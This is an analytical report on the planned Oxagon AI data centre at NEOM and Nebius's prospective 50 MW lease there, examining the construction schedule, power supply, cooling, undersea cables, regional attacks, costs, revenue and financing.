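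Outside analysts have been more cautious. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal estimated that Saudi Arabia would need up to $42 billion for AI and cloud projects by 2030, assuming that about half of the announced data-centre capacity is delivered. That assumption is not a forecast, but it shows that the consultants did not count on all the announced capacity being built. Fortune also questioned whether Saudi data centres could secure long-term customers after drones struck two AWS sites in the United Arab Emirates and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain.

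Amin says Humain sells all of its capacity before deploying it. He made a similar claim in August 2025, when he told Semafor that Humain had sold out its existing data centres and those under construction. That is hard to reconcile with Oxagon, where the Nebius agreement was still preliminary in October 2026 and the other 50 MW had no announced customer. Amin may have counted Humain's own use as sales, or meant only capacity close to opening.

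Humain has also invested in some of its customers. It put $3 billion into xAI and led a $900 million funding round for Luma AI, and its planned venture fund will back only companies that agree to do some of their computing in Saudi data centres or to employ people in the country. Customers that Humain funds may want Saudi capacity partly because of that funding. Humain has not announced any investment in Nebius, so a binding lease at Oxagon would be better evidence that an outside company wants Saudi capacity at the price on offer.

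## Building, powering and connecting the first 100 MW

The Oxagon campus dates from 10 February 2025, when NEOM and DataVolt signed their agreement. The trade publications MEED and MEES both took the initial $5 billion to cover the full 1.5 GW. That is unlikely, because Martin puts the cost of the first 100 MW at about $1 billion, and at that rate $5 billion would pay for only 500 MW.

Eighteen months of preparation followed. In September 2025, DataVolt signed a memorandum of understanding with South Korea's LG Electronics for cooling equipment. By 12 January 2026, it was evaluating bids for the main building contract from several companies, including India's Larsen & Toubro and Sterling & Wilson. It expected to choose within a month, according to the *DataVolt/ NEOM* entry in MEED Projects' construction database, which also gives June 2026 as the award date. Neither NEOM's announcement of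 the start of construction nor MEED's report on it names a contractor.

On 5 August 2026, The Circuit's *Saudi Arabia to start building $5 billion AI data center at NEOM* reported that work would begin within two to three months. Humain and DataVolt announced the start on 31 August, at the Leap technology fair in Riyadh. The project may have been ahead of schedule, but the announcement could also have been timed for the fair, with only limited site work under way before the main contractor arrived. The framework agreement with Nebius followed on 22 October.

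### The finish date

The published dates for completion do not agree, even when they are only a week apart.

| Date of statement | Origin | What would be ready | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February 2025 | NEOM and DataVolt | First phase of the campus | By 2028 |
| January 2026 | MEED Projects | The campus project as listed | December 2028 |
| 31 August 2026 | Humain and DataVolt, in NEOM's release | First 100 MW | 2028 |
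| 7 September 2026 | DataVolt's chief executive, Rajit Nanda, to Martin | A complete 100 MW data centre | Within 13 months |
| 22 October 2026 | Framework with Nebius | Start of a phased opening | From the fourth quarter of 2027 |

A thirteen-month schedule starting on 7 September 2026 would end on 7 October 2027, a week into the fourth quarter. If it started with the announcement on 31 August, it would end at the end of September, just before the quarter begins. The schedule has no slack if Nebius expects space at the start of the quarter, but about twelve weeks if any date up to 31 December is acceptable.

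A phased opening fits the 2028 date in the August release, but it is harder to reconcile with Nanda's date, because Martin reported a plan to complete the whole 100 MW. October 2027 may be when DataVolt would hand over a finished building, after which customers would need months to install their computers. In that case, Nebius would have powered rooms in the fourth quarter of 2027 but little or no computing to sell.

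### The order of the work

Contractors first level the ground, lay drains and pour foundations. On a salty coast, they must also protect concrete and buried steel against corrosion. This work takes a few months and seldom determines the finish date.

The substation and the grid connection usually take longest. A substation receives electricity at high voltage and steps it down through large transformers, which manufacturers build to order. Buyers have often waited two years or more for them since the AI boom began. If DataVolt ordered its transformers when construction started, they might not arrive until late 2028. The 13-month plan therefore works only if DataVolt ordered them much earlier, bought units intended for another project or arranged a temporary power supply. It has not announced any of these. Nanda also told Martin that DataVolt would use no Chinese components, which excludes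 many suppliers that can deliver electrical equipment and batteries quickly.

Nexithon Technologies, writing about Humain's November loan for substations and power lines, argues that Saudi Arabia is short of timely power connections rather than chip announcements. It is unclear whether any of the loan is for Oxagon.

Contractors can put up the building while the electrical equipment is on order. Data centres are large, simple sheds, and much of the electrical and cooling equipment can arrive as factory-made modules. Contractors then fit the liquid cooling and lay fibre inside the building and out to the cable stations.

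Testing comes next and is hard to shorten. Engineers fill the halls with electric heaters that stand in for the computers, then cut the power to see whether the batteries and generators take over. This normally takes two to three months for a building of this size, followed by perhaps six weeks to install and test the first racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. To meet the 1 October 2027 date, the site would need permanent power by about June 2027, nine months after the start of construction. If power arrived in September, the first GPUs would not be running until 2028, even if everything else were on time.

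### Build times elsewhere

Nanda told Martin that 13 months would make the building the fastest of its kind in the world, but others have come close or done better. At Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe began building the first 200 MW of OpenAI's campus in June 2024, and the first Nvidia racks arrived about a year later. Elon Musk's xAI had 100,000 GPUs in place in Memphis after 122 days in 2024, but it used an empty factory and relied at first on mobile gas turbines. So 13 months is possible for a developer with a lot of money, an experienced contractor and an early supply of power, but DataVolt has yet to show that it has such a contractor or power supply at Oxagon.

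Nebius's site at Vineland is a more ordinary case. Matsumoto (2025), in *Nebius' Monster Microsoft Deal Fuels Further Expansion*, reported that Nebius announced the 300 MW data centre in March 2025 and would deliver capacity to Microsoft in several tranches during 2025 and 2026. Sixteen months after the announcement, Epoch AI estimated that the site had reached only 50 MW, though this may be low. Oxagon is more remote and would have to reach 100 MW in 13 months.

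The closest Saudi comparison is the 50 MW building that MIS is constructing for Humain under a 12-month contract. If it opens around March 2027 as planned, it will show that Saudi contractors can complete a project half the size at almost the pace Nanda promises.

Several sites where Nebius rents space have slipped into the first half of 2027. Missing power connections are the cause, according to the German market report *Bauverzug* (2026), and Nebius's shares fell by more than a tenth on the news. Quarterly revenue rose by 571 per cent, according to Tech.eu's *Nebius sees profits leap, hit by data centre delays* (2026), so weak demand was not the problem. The delays give Nebius more reason to want extra sites such as Oxagon. But because other landlords have recently missed their dates, it will probably ask DataVolt for firm evidence of a grid connection before it signs.

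A developer that finishes a data centre late can still keep its tenant, and the tenant can keep its customers. In 2025 CoreWeave, a larger American rival of Nebius, was waiting for a data centre that an outside developer had failed to finish on time. CoreWeave's customer accepted a later delivery schedule and extended the contract, so its total value stayed the same, Fortune (2025) reported. CoreWeave lowered its revenue forecast for the year slightly and cut planned capital spending for 2025 from at least $20 billion to at most $14 billion. Nebius would probably respond to a delay at Oxagon in a similar way, by postponing its GPU purchases rather than abandoning the site.

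Based on these precedents, the first GPUs at Oxagon are more likely to start working in the first half of 2028 than in the fourth quarter of 2027. That would still be consistent with NEOM's August release.

### Electricity by day and by night

With 30% added for overheads, the first 100 MW would draw 130 MW at full load, or about 1.1 terawatt-hours a year.

Most of the wind and solar power that Neom's partners have built so far is for the green hydrogen plant at Oxagon, which needs its roughly 4 GW of turbines and panels to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. The data centre would need about 3% of that capacity, and the plant could probably spare some power if hydrogen sells badly. The two projects also share an owner. DataVolt's parent, Vision Invest, has invested in ACWA Power, according to MEED, and ACWA owns a third of the hydrogen company. But neither DataVolt nor Neom has announced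 a contract for the plant's electricity.

The first electricity will therefore probably come from the national grid. MEES wrote in February 2025 that Neom would initially depend on the Saudi grid, which runs mostly on oil and gas, and that the data centre would start on power from thermal plants. A 3 GW high-voltage direct-current link, designed to carry large amounts of power over long distances, was due to connect Neom to the grid in 2027. The first 100 MW would use less than 5% of the link's capacity, so a smaller existing line might be enough at first. The later phases, of up to 1.5 GW, would be hard to power without the link.

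Supplying an average of 130 MW from solar power would take roughly 450 MW of panels, because panels in the region average about 25% to 30% of their maximum output over a year. Without wind, covering twelve hours of darkness would also take 1,560 megawatt-hours of storage. The north-west coast often has strong winds after sunset, which would reduce the storage needed, but operators of AI data centres cannot count on wind every night.

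MEED Projects lists large batteries and gas turbines as backup, enough to run the campus without outside power for up to about 48 hours. Running the first 100 MW for that long would take 6,240 megawatt-hours, four times as much as a windless night requires. Batteries of that size would be very expensive, so the turbines would presumably supply most of the power in a long outage. The turbines are supposed to be able to burn green hydrogen, but such turbines can normally burn natural gas too. The specification covers the full campus, and DataVolt may not install all of the backup with the first 100 MW.

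### The "net zero" claim

In its 2025 release, Neom described the campus as designed to operate at net zero but called a fully renewable supply an "ambition". Three months later, a promotional text for Neom in FARA (2025), the US register of foreign agents, advertised the region's first fully sustainable, net-zero AI data centre without that qualification. In its August 2026 release, Neom expected the building to "integrate renewable energy sources" and did not mention net zero.

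Neither NEOM release specifies a method for reaching "net zero", which can mean several things. Under the strictest definition, clean power stations supply the data centre in every hour of the year. Under a looser one, the operator buys as much renewable electricity over a year as it consumes, even if gas plants power the computers at night. An even looser definition lets the operator buy carbon credits to offset its emissions. None of the usual methods for electricity covers the emissions from making the concrete, steel and chips.

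If the Saudi grid emits about 0.6 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, a plausible figure for a system that burns mainly gas and oil, running the first 100 MW on grid power at full load would emit close to 700,000 tonnes a year, including about 350,000 tonnes from Nebius's half. Until DataVolt signs a contract with a named wind or solar plant, "net zero" is a design goal, and the August wording better describes what customers should expect in the first years.

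### Cooling on a hot coast

Summer afternoons on this part of the Red Sea coast reach the mid to high thirties Celsius, and the air is often humid. Both make cooling harder, because hot outside air carries away less heat and humid air limits evaporative cooling.

Liquid cooling reduces the need for chillers, the large refrigeration machines that use much of a data centre's overhead power, because it can work with fairly warm water. Nvidia designed Vera Rubin, the successor to the generation that includes the B300, to run on water at up to 45°C. When the outside air is at 38°C, fans and radiators can still cool the water to 45°C and remove most of the heat without chillers. The margin is small, however, and some network and storage equipment still needs cool air, so DataVolt will almost certainly install chillers for that equipment and for the hottest days.

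Evaporative cooling would save electricity but needs fresh water. Removing 100 MW of heat this way would consume about 3,600 cubic metres a day, which at Oxagon would have to come from desalination. That would take less than 1 MW of electricity but require a plant and pipes. Seawater could also carry the heat away through heat exchangers, but it is corrosive, and the warmed water would be discharged near coral reefs. DataVolt has said publicly only that it will use "advanced" liquid cooling, and LG's memorandum is not yet an order.

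Power per rack may be a bigger problem for Nebius than the climate. A MEED Projects entry from January 2026 gives the design density as 50 kW per rack. That is enough for three servers like the HGX B300, which draw around 15 kW each. Nvidia's largest systems, which join 72 GPUs in a single cabinet, need 130 kW or more. Nebius would fill its 50 MW with about 1,000 racks at the lower density or fewer than 400 at the higher one. The higher density requires thicker power lines, larger pipes and stronger floors. DataVolt may have changed the design since January. If it has not, Nebius would have to accept the less dense machines or ask for changes during a 13-month construction schedule.

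### Selling the computing abroad

NEOM's August release does not name any of the undersea cables on which DataVolt's export plan depends. The most likely candidates are two systems that land at Duba, a town just south of Oxagon. One is the Saudi Vision Cable, which runs along the kingdom's Red Sea coast, so traffic for Europe would have to switch to another cable. The other is 2Africa, which Meta and several telecoms companies are laying around Africa. Its southern Red Sea section was still incomplete in late 2025, but data for Europe would take the northern section.

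Distance sets a minimum delay. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in glass fibre. A route from Oxagon through the Gulf of Suez, across Egypt and under the Mediterranean to Marseille is roughly 3,500 km long:

3,500 km ÷ 200 km per millisecond = 17.5 milliseconds each way, or 35 milliseconds for the round trip.

Network equipment and indirect routes would raise the delay to perhaps 40 or 50 milliseconds. A customer in Frankfurt might see 50 to 60 milliseconds, which is less than the delay between Frankfurt and a data centre on the US east coast.

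Most AI work tolerates this delay. In training, the GPUs exchange large amounts of data with one another inside the building, while the customer only sends in the training data and collects the finished model. Even a petabyte, a million gigabytes, would take less than a day to send over a 100-gigabit connection. Overnight document processing tolerates the delay just as well. A chatbot usually needs a few tenths of a second to begin its answer, so users would not notice an extra twentieth of a second. Voice conversations are more sensitive, and an AI agent that consults a database in Europe a hundred times in a row would take about five seconds longer. Trading systems and the remote control of machines need to be much closer to their users. Whether customers may lawfully send their data to Saudi Arabia is a separate question.

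Undersea cables in the Red Sea are prone to damage. In February 2024 the dragging anchor of the *Rubymar*, a cargo ship that Yemen's Houthis had hit with a missile, probably cut three of them, and repairs took months. In September 2025, damage near Jeddah, probably also caused by a ship's anchor, slowed traffic between Asia and Europe, and Microsoft warned customers of its Azure cloud to expect longer delays.

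Oxagon's position reduces this risk for European customers, because both breaks were well to the south and its traffic to Europe would go north. Customers in India or East Africa would be more exposed. The weak point for Europe is Egypt, where nearly all the cables between the Red Sea and the Mediterranean cross a narrow strip of land. If that route failed, data could go south and around Africa, but the distance of some 20,000 km would raise the round-trip time to 200 milliseconds or more. Training could continue despite the delay, but some interactive services would suffer. Nebius will want at least two separate routes before it sells Oxagon's capacity to European companies.

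### Attacks on Saudi Arabia and on data centres in the Gulf

The companies signed the framework during a war. On 8 September, Ben Ari (2026) reported in *Yemen truce unravels as Houthis attack Saudi Arabia and ground fighting intensifies* that the Houthis had fired dozens of missiles and drones at Saudi energy sites and wounded at least 73 people. On 21 October, the day before the Nebius announcement, Houthi strikes killed at least one person at Dammam's civilian airport and two at an oil field, according to MarineLink's *Oil Prices Surge as Attacks on Saudi Arabia Fuel Supply Concerns* (2026).

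The attacks continued in November and reached the headquarters of Humain's owners. Outlook India's *Houthi Attacks On Saudi Arabia* (2026) reported damage to the Public Investment Fund's tower in Riyadh, and Al-Monitor's *Houthis claim attack on Riyadh financial district, Aramco tower damaged* (2026) cited witnesses who described damage to an Aramco skyscraper. On 28 November the Houthis claimed strikes on Riyadh's airport and the Jazan oil refinery, according to The Irish Times' *Houthis claim attacks on Riyadh airport and energy sites in Saudi Arabia* (2026).

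None of the reported strikes appears to have hit Neom. Oxagon is about 1,400 km from the Houthis' territory in northern Yemen, farther than Riyadh and somewhat farther than Dammam. It is still within range, because the Houthis have repeatedly fired at the Israeli port of Eilat, more than 200 km north of Oxagon. The Jerusalem Post's *Houthi attacks prompt Saudi Yanbu warnings as missile intercepted near Medina* reported that the Saudi authorities have issued danger alerts at Yanbu, on the Red Sea coast roughly 450 km south of Oxagon. The planned 3 GW power link to Neom starts in the Yanbu area, so an attack there could delay or interrupt Oxagon's electricity even if the data centre is not hit.

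Data centres have also become targets. Drones struck Amazon's sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and in September 2026 Amazon said that it could not reactivate certain data centres there, according to Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026). Lasting damage of this kind would be worse for Nebius, which would own the machines in the building, than a temporary loss of power.

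Neither NEOM's August release nor the MEED Projects entry describes any protection against air attack. Batteries and turbines would keep the computers running after a strike on the grid, but transformers and cooling equipment usually stand outdoors, where even debris from an intercepted drone can disable them. The Saudi military provides the main defence. An operator can add walls between transformers, keep spare parts on site and divide the plant into sections that fail separately. Nebius could also protect its customers' work by storing copies in another country. A training job could then restart elsewhere from its last saved state if Nebius had free GPUs.

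The war can slow construction even if no missile lands near Oxagon. Equipment from Europe can reach its port through the Suez Canal, but cargo from South Korea or India has to pass Yemen, go around Africa or cross Saudi Arabia by road from a Gulf port. LG and the two Indian bidders would have to choose among these routes. Specialist engineers may also be reluctant to come. MarineLink reported that the US State Department planned to withdraw staff members' families from several more of its missions in the region.

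### Neom's cutbacks

Saudi Arabia has been shrinking Neom for several years. The Line, a planned 170 km long city and the best-known part of the project, would have cost far more than the state was willing to finance, and PIF cut the book value of its giant construction projects by about $8 billion at the end of 2024. Data Center Dynamics (2025) described Neom as well behind its original schedule. It also noted that at least 20,000 members of the Huwaitat tribe faced eviction from their home on the site, which may trouble some foreign customers.

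Oxagon seems to have fared better than the rest of Neom. It has a working port and an industrial purpose, and the Financial Times reported in January 2026 that a smaller Neom could become a hub for data centres. DataVolt also plans to raise its own money, so construction does not depend directly on Neom's budget. A smaller Neom would leave more power, water and construction workers for the projects that remain.

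The shared infrastructure is more vulnerable. Besides land, a data centre on a remote coast needs roads, desalinated water, a grid connection and housing for hundreds of workers. Neom planned these for a much larger development. With fewer users to share the cost, each might pay more, or Neom might postpone some of the work. The grid connection matters most. If the state delays it to save money, there may still be enough electricity for the first 100 MW, but the 360 MW phase would be in doubt.

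Earlier plans for data centres at Neom have a mixed record. Tonomus, Neom's technology company, opened an 18,000-square-metre data centre in July 2023, according to Data Center Dynamics, so Martin's description of DataVolt's building as the first in Neom is not quite right. A $500 million joint venture announced in October 2021, later called ZeroPointDC, was to build data centres at Oxagon itself, but Martin's description suggests that it had not opened one there.

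### What outsiders can check

Satellite images are the best independent evidence of construction. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites pass every five days or so, and their free images have pixels 10 metres wide, enough to show cleared ground, foundations and a finished roof. Sharper commercial images show transformers and chillers, which Epoch AI uses to estimate capacity. Such images still reach the public despite the war. The National's *Fighting intensifies as Houthis and Saudi-led coalition in Yemen report attacks* (2026) includes an image from 22 September that shows repairs to Saudi Arabia's East-West oil pipeline days after a drone attack.

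If the campus is to start opening in the fourth quarter of 2027, the frame of the first hall should be standing by about March 2027, and the substation should have its transformers by May or June. Chillers or radiators should be in place by early summer and running by August. A cleared but empty site in March would make the opening date very unlikely. A finished building without transformers would also suggest a delay, though less obviously.

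Contract announcements could come before any of this. Larsen & Toubro is listed in India and must disclose large orders to the stock exchange, so a contract at Oxagon would probably become public even if DataVolt didn't announce it. LG might announce a firm order for cooling equipment. The most useful news would be an order for transformers with a delivery date, or confirmation from the Saudi grid operator that it has connected the site.

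## What 50 MW would cost and who would pay

Nebius's half of the first 100 MW would cost about $2.5 billion to build and fill with computers. If the final contract is for colocation, DataVolt and Humain would pay roughly $500 million of that for the building, and Nebius would pay about $2 billion for the computers.

### The building and the computers

DataVolt's estimate of about $1 billion for 100 MW equals $10 million per MW. This looks realistic, since Humain is paying MIS the same rate for its first 50 MW building and MEED's valuation of the Al-Saad project in Riyadh also implies it. The estimate may exclude the grid connection, but that costs little by comparison. A loan that Humain signed in November 2026 provides up to $373 million for grid equipment serving as much as 1 GW, or less than $0.4 million per MW.

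The cost of the computers is less certain, and there are two ways to estimate it. One way is to subtract the cost of the building from the cost of a complete facility. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in August 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs $50 to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia. At that rate 50 MW would cost $2.5 to $3.0 billion, or $2.0 to $2.5 billion without the $500 million building.

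The second estimate uses Nebius's own contracts. ServerNews' *+571 % к выручке за год, капзатраты $40–$45 млрд и безубыточность* (2026) reported that contracts signed in the third quarter of 2026 were worth more than $25 million per MW a year, and that comparable contracts of one to three years paid back in 19 months. If payback means the time until sales equal the investment, the calculation is:

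$25 million × 19 ÷ 12 = about $39.6 million per MW, or $1.98 billion for 50 MW.

Both methods put the cost of 50 MW at about $2 billion, or $40 million per MW. At that rate, the $40 to $45 billion Nebius plans to spend in 2027 would buy 1,000 to 1,125 MW, which fits its plan to add more than 1 GW that year. But some of that money will go on buildings and on equipment for 2028.

The second estimate depends on how Nebius defines its measures. ServerNews describes the 19-month payback as based on revenue, which excludes rent, electricity and staff. If those took 23% of sales, Nebius would need about 25 months to recover its money. If the 19-month figure already accounts for them, the machines must cost less, about $30 million per MW. It is also unclear whether Nebius counts megawatts of IT load or of total supply. With the 30% overhead assumed earlier, $25 million per MW of supply would be $32.5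 million per MW of IT load, and the implied cost of the machines would rise in proportion.

Machines for late 2027 may also cost more per megawatt than those Nebius is buying now. The estimates below use $2 billion, but $2.5 billion is plausible.

### What 50 MW could earn

At $25 million per MW a year, Nebius would sell $1.25 billion of computing annually from 50 MW. If a GPU uses 2 kW, including its share of the server and network, that rate equals $5.70 per GPU-hour. According to *Nebius Group N.V* (2026), an equity research note based on the company's US filings, the median price at neoclouds in August 2026 was $4.17 an hour for the older H100, and the large clouds charged $7.20 to $7.95 for a GPU in Nvidia's GB300 systems. So $25 million per MW is plausible for new machines at 2026 prices.

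Prices depend heavily on contract length. On its second-quarter earnings call, Nebius (2026) put contracts of one to three years at $20 to $25 million per MW and said it was negotiating deals of up to six months at $40 to $50 million. The research note gives an average of $12 million per MW for all of Nebius's 2026 business, including older contracts.

| Price per MW a year | All 50 MW sold | 80% sold | Half sold |
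|---|---|---|---|
| $12 million | $600 million | $480 million | $300 million |
| $20 million | $1.0 billion | $800 million | $500 million |
| $25 million | $1.25 billion | $1.0 billion | $625 million |
| $40 million | $2.0 billion | $1.6 billion | $1.0 billion |

Earning these sales would cost Nebius about $560 million a year. The largest cost is the machines, at $400 million a year when their price is spread over five years. Rent of $120 per kilowatt a month would add $72 million, electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour $28 million, and interest of 6% on $1 billion of debt $60 million. The rent, electricity price and debt are assumptions, since the companies have published none of them.

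On these figures, Nebius would break even with 45% of the capacity sold if revenue were $25 million per MW, or 93% if it were $12 million. This excludes staff, repairs and network links. Across the company, the cost of revenue without depreciation was 23% of sales in the second quarter. At that rate, it would be about $290 million on full sales from Oxagon at $25 million per MW, compared with the $100 million allowed here for rent and electricity. Using the higher figure would raise the break-even share at $25 million per MW to about 60%, and at $12 million Nebius would lose money even if it sold all the capacity.

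Nebius would sell the Oxagon capacity at 2028 prices, which may be quite different from today's. So far prices have risen. The winning price in Nebius's first capacity auction, held in the second quarter, was 15% above its previous highest price for Blackwell GPUs. According to the research note, prices could fall back towards $12 million at renewal if the supply of GPUs catches up with demand. The risk is greatest with short contracts, because after a one-year contract Nebius would still have to earn more than a third of the purchase price from later customers.

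### The cost of a six-month delay

If all 50 MW at Oxagon opened on 1 October 2027, Nebius could sell about $313 million of computing that year and $1.25 billion in 2028. If only half opened in October, 2027 sales would be $156 million, little more than 1% of the $12 to $13 billion in revenue Nebius expects that year. An opening on 1 April 2028 would reduce 2028 sales to about $940 million.

A six-month delay postpones $625 million of sales, but the loss depends mainly on whether Nebius has already bought the GPUs. If they are sitting in storage, Nebius pays about $60 million in interest on $2 billion, and the GPUs lose six months of a five-year life, worth another $200 million. Nebius avoids most of these losses if it learns of the delay early enough to postpone its order or send the GPUs to another site.

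DataVolt and Humain would lose much less from the same delay. Six months of rent from Nebius would be $36 million on the assumption above, and interest on a construction loan might add $25 million. Rent credits like those in the AIB contract would therefore repay only a small part of Nebius's loss. To protect itself, Nebius would need reliable progress reports and the right to end the contract.

Nebius's infrastructure chief, Andrey Korolenko, said on the second-quarter call that most of the company's contracts let it choose the location within a region. If a building is late, Nebius can therefore sometimes serve the customer from another site. But it has no other announced site in Saudi Arabia, so a customer who wants its computing there would have to wait.

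### Nebius's results and spending

Nebius's revenue was $980.8 million in the third quarter of 2026. At $25 million per MW, a full year of sales from Oxagon would exceed that quarterly revenue. However, the company expects to be many times larger by 2028.

Nebius is growing mainly by spending far more than it earns. In the first nine months of 2026, its revenue was $1.96 billion, according to Telecompaper's *Nebius revenue jumps 571 percent to USD 981 million in Q3* (2026), while its capital spending was $15.4 billion. The company now expects to spend about $27 billion in 2026, up from an earlier plan of $20 to $25 billion, and $40 to $45 billion in 2027, as 第一财经's *Nebius第三季度营收9.81亿美元，同比增长571%* (2026) also reported. That left about $11.6 billion to spend in the last quarter of 2026, more than the $7.43 billion in cash it held at the end of September, so it has to keep raising money.

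Nebius made a small operating profit of $50.4 million in the third quarter. It had a net loss of $37.5 million after interest of $112.5 million and a one-off charge of $49.5 million for converting debt into shares, according to 金融界's *股价跳水！Nebius(NBIS.US)全年营收指引不及预期、明年资本开支指引超400亿美元，难缓AI支出融资担忧* (2026). Nebius expects to break even before tax in the fourth quarter of 2027, when Oxagon is due to start opening.

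Oxagon's 50 MW would equal 1.25% of the 4 GW of contracted power Nebius reported, which is its measure of the electrical capacity it has secured. Most of this capacity does not exist yet. Korolenko expected nearly all of a larger 5 GW target to come online over the next three to three and a half years. If Nebius bought all the machines for Oxagon in 2027, they would account for 4 to 5% of its capital spending that year.

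Nebius wants to reach 5 GW of contracted power by the end of 2026, which gives it a reason to sign more sites quickly. The full 50 MW at Oxagon would supply a twentieth of the gigawatt it still needs. A preliminary agreement should not count as contracted power, so Nebius's year-end total may show little about Oxagon unless the company lists its sites.

### Prepayments and asset-backed loans

Nebius's customers are its largest source of outside money. A customer who prepays gives Nebius part of the contract price before the GPUs are running, and Nebius uses the money to buy them. It records the payment as a liability because it owes the customer computing. In the first half of 2026, Nebius reported $4.5 billion of cash from operations, and all but $109 million of it came from prepayments, according to the research note.

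About 70% of the deals Nebius closed in the second quarter included a prepayment, and on its four largest the prepayment covered 50 to 60% of the related capital spending. In the third quarter, prepayments exceeded 100% of that spending on contracts that met certain criteria. Prepayments that large are possible only on longer contracts. At $25 million per MW a year, a three-year contract is worth $75 million per MW, so a customer who pays about 53% in advance covers the full $40 million cost of the machines. A one-year contract, even if fully prepaid, would leave more than a third of that cost uncovered.

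For Oxagon, prepayments on second-quarter terms would bring in $1.0 to $1.2 billion, and Nebius would have to raise the other $0.8 to $1.0 billion. On the best third-quarter terms, prepayments would cover the full cost of the machines. But customers might ask for a discount or a right to a refund before prepaying for a new building in a country at war.

Nebius also took out its first asset-backed loan in July 2026, for $775 million. The lender has a claim on GPUs already in service, a customer contract, and the payments they bring in. The customer is investment-grade, meaning that credit-rating agencies consider it unlikely to default. The interest rate is 2.5 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark for overnight borrowing in dollars. CoreWeave had to accept 5.5 points above SOFR on a loan it renegotiated in August. On $1 billion, that three-point difference costs $30 million a year.

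Nebius would find it hard to get a loan like the July one for Oxagon before the site opens, because the lender wanted machines that were already running. It would need other money to buy the GPUs first and could refinance them later. It would also need an investment-grade customer for the Saudi capacity, and a lender might still charge more because the collateral would be within range of Houthi missiles.

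Nebius has also sold shares and convertible notes. Convertible notes are debt that the holder can exchange for shares, so investors accept a lower interest rate. In August it issued $5 billion of them at interest rates of 0.5% and 4.5%. If the holders do not convert, it must repay 110% and 125% of the original amount, so the debt would cost Nebius more than the interest alone.

### Investors' worries and the company's answer

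Nebius's shares fell by as much as 20% on 12 November, the day of the third-quarter report, according to 东方财富网's *新云厂商Nebius下调营收预期 巨额资本开支引发市场担忧 股价重挫20%* (2026). Investors worried about how the company would fund its spending and whether it would pay off. A lower share price also makes the spending harder to fund. In the second quarter Nebius raised $2.8 billion by selling 12.7 million shares at an average of $224, and at a price 20% lower it would have to sell 25% more shares to raise the same amount.

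Nebius's founder and chief executive, Arkady Volozh, answered in his letter to shareholders that customers were signing longer contracts at higher prices and paying more in advance. Nebius had signed contracts worth more than $12 billion since the start of the third quarter, and the software companies Databricks, Datadog, Palantir and Snowflake had made their first multi-year commitments. Nebius expects $17 billion to $20 billion of prepayments in 2027, up from about $10 billion in 2026.

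Volozh also wrote that prepayments and asset-backed loans would cover 75 to 85% of capital spending in 2027, according to 金融界. ServerNews reports that this percentage also includes Nebius's own cash, in which case prepayments and loans would cover less. Either way, 15 to 25% of the spending, or $6 billion to $11 billion, remains to be funded.

This answers doubts about demand better than doubts about funding. The prepayments of more than 100% apply only to selected contracts. Across the company, $10 billion of prepayments would cover 37% of the $27 billion that Nebius is spending in 2026, and the forecast for 2027 implies a little over 40%. The accounts so far also show little of the $12 billion in new contracts. Contracted revenue still to be delivered rose only from $37.5 billion to $38.7 billion during the third quarter. Adding back the revenue Nebius recognised in those three months gives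 a net addition of about $2.2 billion. Nebius probably signed much of the rest in October and November.

Some critics worry that a fall in AI investment could stop the prepayments before it reduced the need for computing, because many of the AI companies that prepay are losing money and rely on their own investors. Nvidia is also part of this chain of funding, since it invested $2 billion in Nebius in March 2026 and sells it GPUs. The research note found no reported default on a neocloud contract by late August, which is reassuring but covers only a period of rising prices.

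Accounting is another worry, because at the start of 2026 Nebius began spreading the cost of its servers over five years instead of four. For $2 billion of machines at Oxagon, that cuts the annual charge from $500 million to $400 million without changing what Nebius pays. If the machines were worth little after three years, they would cost $667 million a year. With annual sales of $25 million per MW, the site would probably still make a profit, but at $12 million per MW the machines alone would cost more than the site's sales.

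The research note projected that Nebius shares, then about $214, would be worth $28 to $42 at the end of 2029 in its worst case and $700 to $710 in its best. Nebius can probably afford Oxagon, because $2 billion is a small part of its budget. A shortage of money would affect many sites at once, and Nebius would probably keep those with binding contracts and prepaid customers and drop a Saudi site it had not yet committed to.

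### DataVolt's loan

DataVolt's chief executive, Rajit Nanda, told Martin in September 2026 that the company was close to securing finance for the first building. Neither DataVolt nor a lender appears to have announced a loan since. DataVolt and Humain may be paying for the early work themselves, which is common, but they will need most of the $1 billion once the electrical and cooling equipment arrives.

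If DataVolt and Humain put in $300 million of their own and borrowed $700 million at 7%, to be repaid from the rent in equal instalments, they would owe $88 million a year over 12 years or $171 million a year over five. Nebius's assumed rent of $72 million a year would cover about 80% of the payments on the 12-year loan and just over 40% of those on the five-year loan.

A 12-year lease like AIB's would therefore nearly support the loan for the whole building, even with the other half empty. A five-year lease like the one in Israel would leave the lender relying on a renewal or other tenants. Lenders also normally want the rent to exceed the repayments by a fifth or more, so DataVolt will probably need a second tenant, a smaller loan or a guarantee from Humain. Humain can afford a guarantee, since Aramco's $2.6 billion in cash for 2026 is more than twice the cost of the building.

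### Infra's loans to Humain

Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund (Infra), a state lender, is another possible source of money. On 9 November 2026 Infra and Humain announced two financing agreements worth up to 2.5 billion riyals ($667 million), in a statement carried in TradeArabia's *Infra, Humain ink $667m financing deals for Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). One agreement funds GPUs and the other funds data-centre power infrastructure, as أخبار 24's *صندوق البنية التحتية يموّل "هيوماين" بـ2.5 مليار ريال* also reported.

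According to Nexithon Technologies, Humain's GPU loan is for up to 1.1 billion riyals ($293 million) and covers about 25 MW of IT load. The power loan is for up to 1.4 billion riyals ($373 million). Both follow the non-binding framework of January 2026 for up to 4.5 billion riyals and 250 MW. Infra and Humain have not disclosed the interest rates, the repayment periods or how much Humain has drawn.

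The GPU loan provides less than $12 million per MW, while the machines cost about $40 million per MW. Unless Humain is buying much cheaper equipment, the loan would pay for less than a third of the machines for 25 MW, and Humain has to fund the rest.

Neither loan is likely to pay for Nebius's machines, since Nebius plans to install its own. The power loan could help fund Oxagon, but neither company has linked it to the site. It covers up to 1 GW, ten times the capacity that Humain is developing there with DataVolt, so most of the loan is probably for Humain's projects elsewhere.

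Infra's lending rules may matter more to Oxagon than these two loans. According to Nexithon's account of Infra's published criteria, customers must have contracted for at least half of a project's capacity, or be in advanced negotiations for it, at financial close, when the lender and borrower complete the loan documents. The rule's exact wording is uncertain.

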